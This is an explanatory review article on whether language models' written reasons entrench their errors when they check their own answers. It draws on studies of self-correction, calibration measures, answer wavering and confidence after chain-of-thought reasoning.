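# Do language models' own justifications entrench their errors during self-correction?

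## What would it mean for a model's justification to entrench its error?

Self-correction is the practice of having a language model revise its own output. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, uses the term broadly for any method in which models refine a response at the time of use, sometimes with the help of a code interpreter or a search engine. In the narrower case of intrinsic self-correction, the model gets no information from tools, correct answers, people or other models about whether its first attempt was wrong. The hope is that recognizing an error is easier than avoiding one. Intrinsic self-correction often fails, though, and one possible reason is what the model's context contains when it checks its answer.

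Suppose a user asks a model whether Venice or Vladivostok is further north. The correct answer is Venice, which lies at about 45 degrees north, while Vladivostok lies at about 43. The model answers "Vladivostok", and adds that the city is in Russia, that its winters are bitter, and that Venice is on the mild Adriatic. When the user asks it to check, the model replies that Vladivostok, with its frozen harbour, is indeed further north. The model's original reasons were true but didn't show which city is further north, and they were still in the conversation when it checked its answer. Would the model have been more likely to drop its answer if it had written only "Vladivostok"?

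### How earlier text reaches the review

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the text so far. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, write the probability of a whole reply as a product of these steps:

$$P(\text{reply} \mid h) = P(w_1 \mid h) \times P(w_2 \mid h, w_1) \times \cdots \times P(w_n \mid h, w_1, \ldots, w_{n-1})$$

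Here *h* is the conversation so far, and *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the tokens of the reply. When the user asks for a check, *h* contains the question, the first answer, the reasons given for it and the request. The model has no separate record of how it arrived at "Vladivostok", except any hidden reasoning the provider carries over between turns.

Chat roles are labels that mark who each piece of text comes from. In the first version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2024) lists roles for the end user, the assistant (the model itself), tools and the application's developer (formerly called "system"), and notes that the application sets the role, not the model. The application also normally supplies the conversation history. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, each new request carries the full conversation by default, with the model's last reply added as an assistant message. Anthropic also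 tells developers that they can write assistant messages themselves, so a message with that label may not have come from the model.

Most of the experiments on this subject depend on that freedom. An experimenter can delete the reasons and leave the answer, or move the whole passage into the user's message. The experimenter can also plant a mistake the model never made, an injected error, where a natural error is one the model produced itself. (Psychologists do something similar to people in studies of choice blindness, where a person defends a choice that somebody has secretly swapped.)

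A model can check its work within the same response, as when it doubts a step halfway through its reasoning and starts again. It can also do so in a later turn, as in the Venice exchange, or in a fresh conversation, where it sees the earlier attempt only if someone pastes it in.

### Reasoning and rationalization

A justification is any text a model writes in support of an answer, whether before or after the answer. When a model works through a long multiplication and then states the product, the steps may well have produced the result, since every later token depends on them. In the Venice exchange, the model wrote "Vladivostok" before it mentioned the winters, so what it wrote about the winters could not have caused that answer. Reasons given after an answer might still accurately describe what led to it. If they do not, and only support an answer the model had already settled on, they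 are a rationalization.

The order on the page is an imperfect guide, though, because a model may settle on an answer internally before it writes its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that precedes a final answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) calls this post-hoc reasoning and describes the answer as "pre-committed". One of the paper's tests replaces the chain of thought with an ellipsis; if the model still gives the same answer, it did not need the chain. The paper calls a faulty chain confabulation if the conclusion follows from false premises, and non-entailment if the premises are true but the conclusion does not follow. Psychologists use "confabulation" more broadly, for sincere but false accounts of one's own choices. The case for Vladivostok is an example of non-entailment.

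A justification could entrench an error whether it is the mistaken reasoning that led to the answer or a rationalization of that answer. Both stay in the conversation, and either could influence the model when it checks its work.

### Confidence and calibration

A justification might leave the answer where it was and still raise the model's confidence in it. Researchers measure confidence in two main ways.

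Token-probability confidence comes from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in its answer. For a multiple-choice question, it is the probability of the chosen letter, such as "B". Longer answers require a method for combining token probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) uses the geometric mean, so that the score does not depend on the answer's length. If a model splits "Vladivostok" into three tokens with probabilities 0.60, 0.99 and 0.99, the whole word has probability 0.59 but a geometric mean of 0.84, so figures from different methods are not directly comparable. In another variant, P(True), the model is shown an answer and asked whether it is correct, and the score is the probability it assigns to the word "true".

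Verbal confidence is the confidence a model outputs when prompted for it, as a percentage or on a scale from "very low" to "very high". *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) writes the probability of a stated confidence *c* as π(*c* | *x*, *r*, *a*), where *x* is the question, *r* is the reasoning and *a* is the answer. Confidence stated after reasoning is therefore conditioned on that reasoning, which is why *CALIBER* (2026) treats it as a different estimate from confidence stated before reasoning.

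Another difference is that a stated percentage becomes part of the conversation, whereas an experimenter can record a token probability without adding any text. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) record a model's confidence in its first answer this way. They then run a second turn in which the model sees neither the answer nor the recorded confidence, which no one can do with a human participant.

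A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so 70% of the answers it holds at 70% confidence should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between each bin's average confidence and its share of correct answers, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's confidence in each answer and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

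$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr| \qquad\qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Take ten answers, six right and four wrong, and three ways a model might spread its confidence over them:

| Confidence in the ten answers | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on five answers (three right), 60% on the other five (three right) | 0.15 | 0.285 |
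| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 |
| 90% on the six right answers, 10% on the four wrong ones | 0.10 | 0.01 |

In the first row, the 90% bin is off by 30 points and holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.15; the 60% bin is exact. The second row has a perfect ECE, but its confidence scores don't help find the four errors. The third row's scores completely separate right answers from wrong ones, yet its ECE is worse than the second row's. Its Brier score is far better, because the Brier score also penalizes failing to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) uses both measures for that reason.

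Neither number measures entrenchment directly, because both average over right and wrong answers. If writing reasons raised a model's confidence in every answer by ten points, an underconfident model would become better calibrated and an overconfident one worse. Measuring entrenchment requires looking only at the wrong answers and comparing the model's confidence in them with and without its reasons in view.

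### A measure of entrenchment

Take the questions that a model has answered wrongly and have it review each one in two copies of the conversation. One copy shows the answer with the model's reasons, the other shows the answer alone. Entrenchment is the difference between the rates at which the wrong answer survives:

$$E = P(\text{kept} \mid \text{answer and reasons shown}) - P(\text{kept} \mid \text{answer alone shown})$$

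If the model keeps 80 of 100 wrong answers with its reasons in view and 65 without them, *E* is 15 percentage points. A value of zero would mean that the reasons make no difference. *E* could also be negative, because a mistake is easier to spot when the steps are written out. The effect on confidence can be measured the same way, by taking the model's average confidence in its wrong answers with the reasons in view and subtracting the average without them.

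Running the comparison on right answers too is helpful, because reasons that make every answer harder to give up also protect the right ones. Whether they do more harm than good depends on how often the model was right to begin with. For this reason, Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, an experiment on advice, separates the rate at which right answers are abandoned after wrong advice from the rate at which wrong answers are fixed after correct advice.

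*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses the word differently, defining belief entrenchment as a pattern across many updates. An ideal reasoner's change in belief should not be predictable from its initial belief, because the initial belief should already account for anything predictable. The paper therefore regresses the change in belief on the initial belief. A positive slope means that high initial beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall. The measure needs no answer key, so it suits forecasts and matters of opinion. It cannot isolate the effect of written reasons, because it does not compare the same review with and without them.

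*E* needs two conditions, and two more make it possible to interpret the result:

| What the model sees at the review | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| The question, with its first answer hidden | The baseline: how often the wrong answer comes back by itself |
| The question and its own answer | Against the baseline, the effect of seeing the answer |
| The question, its own answer and its reasons | Against the answer alone, entrenchment |
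| The same answer and reasons, attributed to someone else | Against the model's own version, the ownership effect |

Kumaran and colleagues create the hidden condition by replacing the model's answer with "xx" and telling the model about the replacement. Ni comes closest to running all four conditions. Ni shows the model its recorded reasoning and answer as its own previous turn, shows them as another participant's worked solution, shows only the answer line, or shows neither. A further participant then gives advice. Each version that shows earlier text is also run without the advice, so that the model is simply asked to keep or change the answer.

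Every pair of conditions differs in more than one respect. Adding reasons also makes the text longer, so a model might keep an answer because of the amount of text around it, regardless of content. Ni controls for this with filler of matching length ("Let me think about this carefully"). Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, also control for length, by inserting into the model's turn a bare verdict, a rationale by the same model, or a rationale twice as long. Changing the attribution also changes the layout, because the model's own text is a separate assistant message, while a quoted solution appears within the user's message.

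### Other reasons a wrong answer survives

The Venice exchange alone is not evidence of entrenchment, because the model may lack the relevant knowledge. If its training left it with no usable information about the latitude of Vladivostok, reviewing its answer won't supply any, whether or not it can see its earlier reasons. When a question has several options, such a model may also switch from one wrong answer to another, so a study should count how often a model keeps its error separately from how often it fails to correct it.

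Alternatively, the model may have the relevant knowledge in some form and still go wrong the same way each time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent when the model's default answer is wrong and fifteen further samples, drawn independently with some randomness, all mean the same thing. Such a model would give "Vladivostok" in a fresh conversation too. Its reasons may then elaborate a mistake they did not cause. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) examines this possibility, which it calls initial-answer persistence, by measuring how often an error in a model's direct answer returns when the model solves the same question with full reasoning.

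The hidden condition exposes this kind of repetition. Huang and Zhang compare their results with a "memoryless redraw", an imaginary second answer generated independently of the first. If a model gives some wrong answer in 70% of independent attempts, it would still keep that answer 70% of the time if its review ignored the earlier turn. If it gives the wrong answer in every attempt, its reasons can't raise that rate any further. Entrenchment can therefore raise the rate of keeping a wrong answer only on questions where the model's answers vary. On the others, it could still raise the model's confidence.

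The remaining rival explanation is the ownership effect, in which a model favours whatever appears as its own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, test for it by placing an identical answer in either the assistant's message or the user's and asking the model how confident it is that the answer is correct. Models also tend to agree with users, which works against the ownership effect by raising confidence in the user's answer. An ownership effect can occur without any reasons. If it is equally strong for a bare answer and an answer with reasons, the subtraction in *E* removes it. If reasons strengthen it, perhaps by making the answer seem more like the assistant's own, it will look like entrenchment, and an experimenter can separate the two only by reattributing both the bare answer and the answer with reasons.

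## How well do models correct themselves without outside feedback?

Few studies of self-correction can detect whether a model's reasons entrench its errors, because few hide those reasons when the model reviews its answer. Researchers usually show a model its first attempt, ask it to look again, and compare its accuracy before and after. The results still show how often models keep wrong answers after a review, and that they often change right answers to wrong ones.

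### Early results, 2023 to 2024

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model writes an answer, gives feedback on it, and revises it using that feedback, with a separate prompt for each step. The feedback should be specific and propose a concrete change. The loop runs up to four times, and each revision prompt includes all the earlier drafts and critiques so that the model can avoid repeating its mistakes. In one example, the model writes a program that adds the numbers from 1 to *n* one by one, gives the feedback that a formula would be faster, and rewrites the program to use *n*(*n*+1)/2.

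Madaan and colleagues' self-correction loop raised the scores of GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks. The large gains came in tasks such as writing dialogue and making code easier to read. On school maths problems, however, GPT-4 improved only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. Madaan and colleagues suggest that a model can miss errors in a chain of reasoning because the reasoning looks consistent. This is close to the entrenchment hypothesis, but they did not compare reviews with and without the reasoning.

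In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced several reported gains to flaws in the experiments. Some experiments checked each answer against the key and stopped as soon as it was correct, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. With two rounds of correction under that rule, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge with five options per question. A model that picked randomly among the options it had not yet tried would fix half its errors in two rounds and reach 87.9%, so guessing could account for most of the gain. Without the key, GPT-3.5 fell to 38.1% after one round. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% on school maths problems after one round, and to 89.0% after a second.

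Another flaw was a weak first prompt. One of the *Self-Refine* tasks was to write a passage using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not clearly require all of them, whereas the feedback step had the model identify which ones were missing. In the original experiment, the loop raised ChatGPT's coverage of the concepts from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, and GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% in a single attempt. Running the loop after that lowered coverage to 75.1%.

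A survey by Kamoi and colleagues, covering work up to May 2024, found the same flaws across the literature. Some *Self-Refine* prompts for the first answer contained examples with the wrong labels, while the prompts for revision had correct ones. The survey found no reliable evidence that a prompted model could correct itself in general tasks, except those where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can check its list one name at a time. The survey identified feedback as the bottleneck, since models revised their answers well when the feedback was reliable.

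These results come from models that are now long out of date, and Huang and colleagues limited their claim to the models of the time by including "yet" in their paper's title. However, their objections to the experiments still hold, and also apply to some newer studies.

### Fixed answers and spoiled answers

A review changes accuracy in two ways: it fixes some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. Let *a* be the share of answers that were right at first, *f* the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and *s* the share of right answers that it spoils. Then:

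$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)\,f - a\,s$$

Suppose a model gets 80% of its answers right, then fixes 20% of its errors and spoils 6% of its right answers. It gains 4 points (0.20 × 0.20) and loses 4.8 (0.80 × 0.06), so its accuracy falls by 0.8 points. To break even, the share of errors it fixes (*f*) must be *a*/(1 − *a*) times the share of right answers it spoils (*s*), where *a* is its initial accuracy. That ratio is 4 for a model that starts at 80% and 19 for one that starts at 95%, so an accurate model must be very selective about what it changes. Accuracy could not fall in those early experiments because they used an answer key to stop the loop once an answer was right, which set *s* to zero.

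*Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, on a set of yes-or-no questions and found results close to those in the worked example. The model first answered 79.7% of the questions correctly. When asked whether it was sure, it corrected 23.1% of its wrong answers but changed 7.9% of its right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points.

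If a model's reasons halved both the rate at which it corrects wrong answers and the rate at which it changes right answers to wrong ones, the loss in the worked example would shrink from 0.8 points to 0.4. The model would correct fewer of its errors yet score higher, so a change in accuracy can't show whether errors became entrenched unless the study also reports the two rates separately.

### Which tasks gain from a second look

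Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, report enough detail to work out both rates. They tested models including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks, and asked the models to review their first answers whether or not they were right. Pooled over the models, accuracy or game score improved on every benchmark.

The largest and most consistent gains came on Boolean satisfiability problems, in which the model gets a list of conditions such as "*x*₁ is true or *x*₄ is false" and must set each variable to true or false so that every condition holds. Checking a solution is mechanical even though finding one can be very hard, and the review prompt told the model to go through the conditions one by one. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%. On average, the review removed about two-thirds of the models' errors.

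Results elsewhere are more mixed. The table gives some of the rates, calculated from the counts in the study. BIG-Bench Extra Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level academic questions.

| Model and test | Right at first | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Boolean satisfiability | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | +18.0 |
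| Gemini 3 Pro, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, short answers | 80.9% | 9% | 0.5% | +1.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, multiple choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | −0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 34.2% | 16% | 27% | +1.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro improved its score on Humanity's Last Exam even though it changed more than a quarter of its correct answers to wrong ones, because about two-thirds of its answers were wrong to begin with. A model that started at 80% and had the same rates of fixing wrong answers and losing correct ones would drop almost 19 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a more extreme case, rising from 11.0% to 13.5% on the same exam while losing more than three-quarters of its originally correct answers. Those answers were probably lucky guesses, and the review mostly produced new guesses.

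Gemini 3 Pro was far more selective when reviewing its answers. It almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one, but it left about nine in ten errors uncorrected. Entrenchment could explain this, but it would be equally consistent with the model lacking the knowledge to do better, or having already made every correction it could while reasoning towards its first answer. Stav and colleagues raise the last possibility themselves. Stronger models released since then may have different rates.

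The study compared gains across 23 kinds of task in BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rated how easy each task was to check and how much reasoning it needed. Gains tended to be larger on tasks rated easier to check (rank correlation 0.65) and on those rated as needing more reasoning (0.54). Accuracy rose by 16.2 points on zebra puzzles, in which the solver combines clues to match people with their houses and habits, but fell by 4.3 points on film recommendations, where there is little to check an answer against.

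Part of the gain from reasoning may come from the prompts. On the short-answer questions, the first prompt asked for the exact string or number, whereas the revision prompt told the model to go straight to the reasoning and the final answer. Some models may therefore have reasoned properly in writing for the first time during the revision. Stav and colleagues made sure that the review added no new information about the task, but letting a model reason at length can help as much as giving it information. This difference between the prompts also makes the result less relevant to entrenchment, because an answer given with few reasons had little to entrench it.

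### Errors that survive the review

A model can fail to correct an error because it doesn't notice the error, or because it notices but can't fix it. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) measured these two failures separately. Li gave three older models 500 of the harder problems from a school maths benchmark, then showed each model its own wrong solutions in full. In one test, the model had to say whether the solution was correct. In another, it had to check each step and correct any errors.

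| Model | Accuracy | Errors | Judged wrong | Fixed in one review | Fixed within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 67.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 60.8% |

The most accurate model, DeepSeek-Chat, fixed the smallest share of its errors, which Li calls the accuracy-correction paradox. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of six frontier models, cites this as a finding about weaker and stronger models in general. The evidence is too weak to support that generalization, because DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors and fixed 5 of them. The 95% confidence interval for its rate is 6% to 35%, which contains GPT-3.5's entire interval of 20% to 34%.

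More importantly, the models were correcting different mistakes. DeepSeek-Chat solved 470 of the 500 problems, so the 30 it missed probably include the hardest or most misleading ones. Li gives a similar explanation, that strong models make "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, while weak models make more arithmetic slips. Calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes and 22% of DeepSeek-Chat's, though each model classified its own mistakes. A fairer comparison would have both models review the same mistakes, which is possible with injected errors.

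Claude 3 Haiku behaved most oddly. It judged nine in ten of its wrong solutions to be correct, yet it fixed 29% of them when told to check the steps. Li suggests that it sometimes solved the problem afresh and reached the right answer without ever recognizing the old one as wrong. If so, a low rate of noticing errors need not mean that they are hard to dislodge. (GPT-3.5's high rate is also hard to interpret. Li showed the models only wrong solutions, so a model that called everything wrong would have scored 100%.)

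One of Li's results does suggest that a model's own text may interfere with correction. Li asked each model to locate its error, then gave it that location as a hint. GPT-3.5's correction rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5%, and Claude 3 Haiku's from 29.1% to 12.8%. DeepSeek-Chat's corrections rose from 5 to 8, although the paper's abstract says that hints hurt every model. The hints may have pointed to the wrong step, or they may have made the models stick more closely to their original reasoning. Li mentions both explanations but doesn't separate their effects.

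Errors can also persist when a model retries a question without seeing its old solution. *More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026) tested small models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each model saw its wrong reasoning and the correct answer, wrote a hint that was meant not to reveal the answer, and then tried the question again with only the hint. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.4 points, and it could not have fallen, since the models retried only the questions they had got wrong. The old reasoning may have distorted the hints, but it was not in the prompt for the final attempt. The errors more likely persisted because these models couldn't work out what had gone wrong.

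In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, to supply trick questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a task with no single right answer. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In half the sessions the models had to invent new questions, and in the other half they had to find existing ones that were not already in published versions of the test. Three models judged the questions. Whenever a question failed, the model that had supplied it had to explain the failure, write itself advice and try again.

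The model learned that its question had failed, so this is not intrinsic self-correction. Even with that help, the share of valid questions rose only from 23% to 44%. Much of that gain could have come from a second try. If each new attempt had the same 23% chance of success as the first, the final figure would be about 41%. For sessions in which models invented questions, the same estimate is 31%, and the actual figure was 28%. For sessions in which they searched for existing questions, the estimate is 49% and the actual figure was 60%, so reflection seems to have helped there. These estimates are rough because they ignore differences between models and prompts.

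Of the second attempts that failed, 85% failed in the same way as the first. Weatherhead and colleagues calculate that chance alone would give 75%, because a few kinds of failure were so common, so the excess of about 10 points is real but modest. In one case, o4-mini proposed a riddle about lily pads that double in number, reasoning that it was widely shared but not part of the test, when it is one of the test's standard questions. On the second attempt, o4-mini gave the same justification and proposed the riddle again. This repetition is consistent with entrenchment, but a model with a fixed false belief about the riddle would do the same without seeing its earlier reasons.

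### Right answers that models abandon

Entrenchment cannot explain why models give up right answers. Zhang and colleagues asked several models 3,270 yes-or-no questions and followed each answer with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." Accuracy fell for every model. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 84.1% to 79.2%, and it abandoned 11.3% of its right answers. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B fell from 69.6% to 49.2%.

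Llama fixed 67.7% of its errors but also overturned 58.8% of its right answers. A study that reviewed only wrong answers would make it look better at correcting itself than it was. On a yes-or-no question, changing a wrong answer always fixes it, so a model that often switches sides will correct many errors even if it can't recognize them. GPT-3.5 Turbo also switched often, changing its answer more than six times in ten rounds of questioning on 81.3% of the questions.

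Zhang and colleagues call this answer wavering, and they found signs of it inside the Llama models. They used a technique called the tuned lens, which estimates the answer a model would give if it stopped processing at a particular layer of its network. After "Are you sure?", these provisional answers switched between right and wrong more often than they had for the first response. The pattern closely resembled the one that followed "You are wrong.", so a neutral request to check may work much like a statement that the answer is mistaken.

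The wording of the request also had a large influence, an effect the paper calls prompt bias. To measure it, Zhang and colleagues removed one part of the conversation at a time and recorded how the probability of the final answer changed. When a model overturned a right answer, the request to reconsider was most often the most influential part. When a model kept a right answer, its own earlier answer was never the most influential part. Repeating the question after the request reduced the share of right answers that GPT-4o overturned from 11.3% to 6.0% and eliminated nearly all of its loss in accuracy.

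The same study found much larger losses when the model had to do chores in a simulated household. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 35.1% to 14.2% on the second attempt. This drop is weaker evidence of wavering, because the model had to repeat a long series of actions and could make a mistake at any step.

How often models change their answers when asked to reconsider varies widely, even between versions from one company. Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, asked models to judge whether arguments were logically valid and then to think again carefully. GPT-4 changed 83% of its answers, while the later GPT-4o changed 18%. Across their tests, rethinking lowered the accuracy of GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2 but not that of GPT-4o. In 2025, after OpenAI had worked on making its models less likely to agree with users, an updated GPT-4o seemed more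 resistant to changing its answers in a few informal trials by Zhang and colleagues.

In both studies, the models gave their first answers without reasons. Zhang and colleagues told them to reply only "yes" or "no" to the factual questions, and Pawitan and Holmes asked for an answer without an explanation. The wavering they found was therefore mostly over answers the models hadn't justified, and a model that had argued for its answer might have been less likely to change it.

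Pawitan and Holmes also tested Self-Discover, a method in which the model chooses reasoning strategies, adapts them to the task and works through a structured plan before it answers. With this method, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2 became much less likely to change their answers, while GPT-4o behaved about the same as before. Better answers could explain some of this, since the method changes how a model reaches its answer as well as how much it writes, but accuracy improved only slightly.

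## Does reasoning before answering raise confidence in wrong answers?

A model that reasons to an answer and then keeps it when questioned may have good reason to. Reasoning often leads to the correct answer, and confidence should rise when it does. Reasoning entrenches an error only if it raises confidence more than is justified, and how much is justified depends on how strongly a convincing argument indicates that the answer is correct.

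### How much a convincing case is worth

Suppose a model is 60% confident in "Vladivostok", and that its answers at this level are right 60% of the time. It then writes a convincing case for Vladivostok. How far its confidence should move depends on how often it could have written one for a wrong answer. Say the model can write a convincing case for 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the answer is right by the ratio of those two rates:

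$$\frac{0.60}{0.40} \times \frac{0.90}{0.80} \approx 1.69$$

Odds of 1.69 to 1 are a probability of about 63%, so the case raises the probability by three percentage points. A model that did not account for how easily it can argue for wrong answers, and treated the case as nine-to-one evidence, would raise the probability to 93%.

Failing to write a convincing case should change the model's confidence more than succeeding. The model fails for 10% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so a failure halves the odds that its answer is right and lowers its confidence from 60% to 43%. Across both outcomes, a model that updated correctly would average 60.8% confidence in its right answers and 58.8% in its wrong ones. Confidence in a particular wrong answer can therefore rise even if the model updates correctly. But average confidence across all wrong answers should not rise, provided the model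 was calibrated to begin with and its answers stay the same.

How often right and wrong answers come with convincing reasoning depends on the task. Few wrong answers to a long multiplication come with steps that all check out, so correct steps are strong evidence that the answer is right. But a fluent model can write a decent case for almost any film recommendation, so a decent case is only weak evidence that the recommendation is good.

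### Direct answers and reasoned answers

In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on MMLU, a benchmark of more than 15,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and five open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier. One prompt told the model to reply with only the letter of its answer, and the other told it to think through at least three steps before giving the letter. The researchers measured the models' confidence using token probabilities.

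Every model was more confident after reasoning. Most were also more accurate, which could justify some of the increase, but confidence rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. Part of that difference may be a ceiling effect, because confidence in right answers was already higher and had less room to rise.

Reasoning also changes which answers a model picks, so the two prompts produce different sets of wrong answers. Fu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the questions where a model chose the same letter both times. Its accuracy on those questions is the same under both prompts, so any change in calibration must come from the confidence scores. The table gives the expected calibration error, where lower is better.

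| Model | All questions, direct | All questions, reasoned | Same answer, direct | Same answer, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

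Across all questions, reasoning improved the calibration of the two OpenAI models, probably because their accuracy rose enough to offset their higher confidence. On questions where the answer stayed the same, calibration got worse for all seven models. The size of the effect ranges from 0.15 for the Llama models to 0.02 for GPT-4o. These figures don't show how much confidence rose for wrong answers alone.

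The increase appeared in almost every subject. In history and moral disputes, where questions need little reasoning, the step-by-step prompt barely changed accuracy and often lowered it, but confidence in wrong answers still rose considerably.

The reasoning came before the answer and may well have produced it, so this is not strictly rationalization. The models also did not review their answers afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra confidence would have made them less likely to correct a wrong one.

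Fu and colleagues suggest that a model assigns a higher probability to an option when the preceding text supports it, and they compare this with the finding that people grow more confident in an answer when they explain it. One of their examples doesn't fit this account very well. A model was asked which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, and it reasoned that all four were, including bradycardia (a slow heartbeat). It then correctly answered bradycardia, with confidence about 10 points higher than when it had answered directly, even though its reasoning contradicted that choice.

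### What a letter's probability measures after reasoning

If a chain of thought ends with "so it must be B", the model will almost certainly answer B, whether or not B is right. The probability of that answer then mostly reflects whether it agrees with the text before it. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) calls this implicit answer conditioning and tests it on models that answer questions about images.

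One study compared each model's confidence with and without reasoning, grouping the questions by whether the model answered correctly in each condition. With reasoning, confidence measured by token probability tended to rise in every group, including the questions that the model got wrong both times. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so length did not cause the rise. Confidence was higher when the reasoning mentioned the eventual answer more often, even among wrong answers.

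The most informative test used 3,900 questions on which the reasoning of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, contained its final answer. Welch and colleagues blanked out every mention of that answer in the reasoning and measured the answer's probability again. They scored how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. The score was 0.50 without reasoning and 0.14 with it. Blanking out the answer raised the score to 0.48, while blanking out the same number of random words raised it only to 0.21. Most of the drop therefore came from the answer already appearing in the reasoning, and much less came from the arguments around it.

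A version of the same model trained to reason at length got 80% of visual maths problems right, against 64% for the ordinary version answering directly. The same ranking score fell from 0.43 to 0.01, so the answer's probability no longer helped to find errors. The share of ten separate attempts that agreed on an answer became much better at finding them.

Welch and colleagues also asked their models whether an answer was correct and used the probability of "yes" as the confidence score. Reasoning did not systematically raise that score. A high letter probability after reasoning in the MMLU results is therefore weak evidence that the model would answer "yes" if asked whether its answer was correct.

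Newer text models are also overconfident after they reason. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them, including five reasoning models, on 21,500 multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's open model GPT-oss, for example, got 78% right with a calibration error of 0.19. The study didn't test the models without reasoning, so it can't show whether reasoning caused the overconfidence.

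Ozaki and colleagues looked instead for phrases in the reasoning that went with high confidence. Some were oddly tentative, such as "option perhaps answer", while phrases about checking for mistakes went with lower confidence. Telling the models to avoid the confidence-raising phrases reduced calibration error in six of the seven models, which they take as evidence that the phrases affect confidence. But telling the models to use the same phrases also reduced the error in five, so the added instructions may have caused the change, rather than the phrases.

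### What stated confidence measures

A model's stated confidence depends on more than the probability of one answer letter. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for two percentages. Before solving a problem, each model estimated its chance of getting it right. Afterwards, given the problem and its own worked answer, it estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

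Seeing the solution mostly improved calibration. GPT-5.4's calibration error fell from 0.48 to 0.29 on logic puzzles, and Claude's fell from 0.19 to 0.11 on maths problems. Neither model changed much on trivia questions. On logic puzzles, however, Claude's error rose from 0.34 to 0.47, and its confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kale added the answer and the reasoning together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

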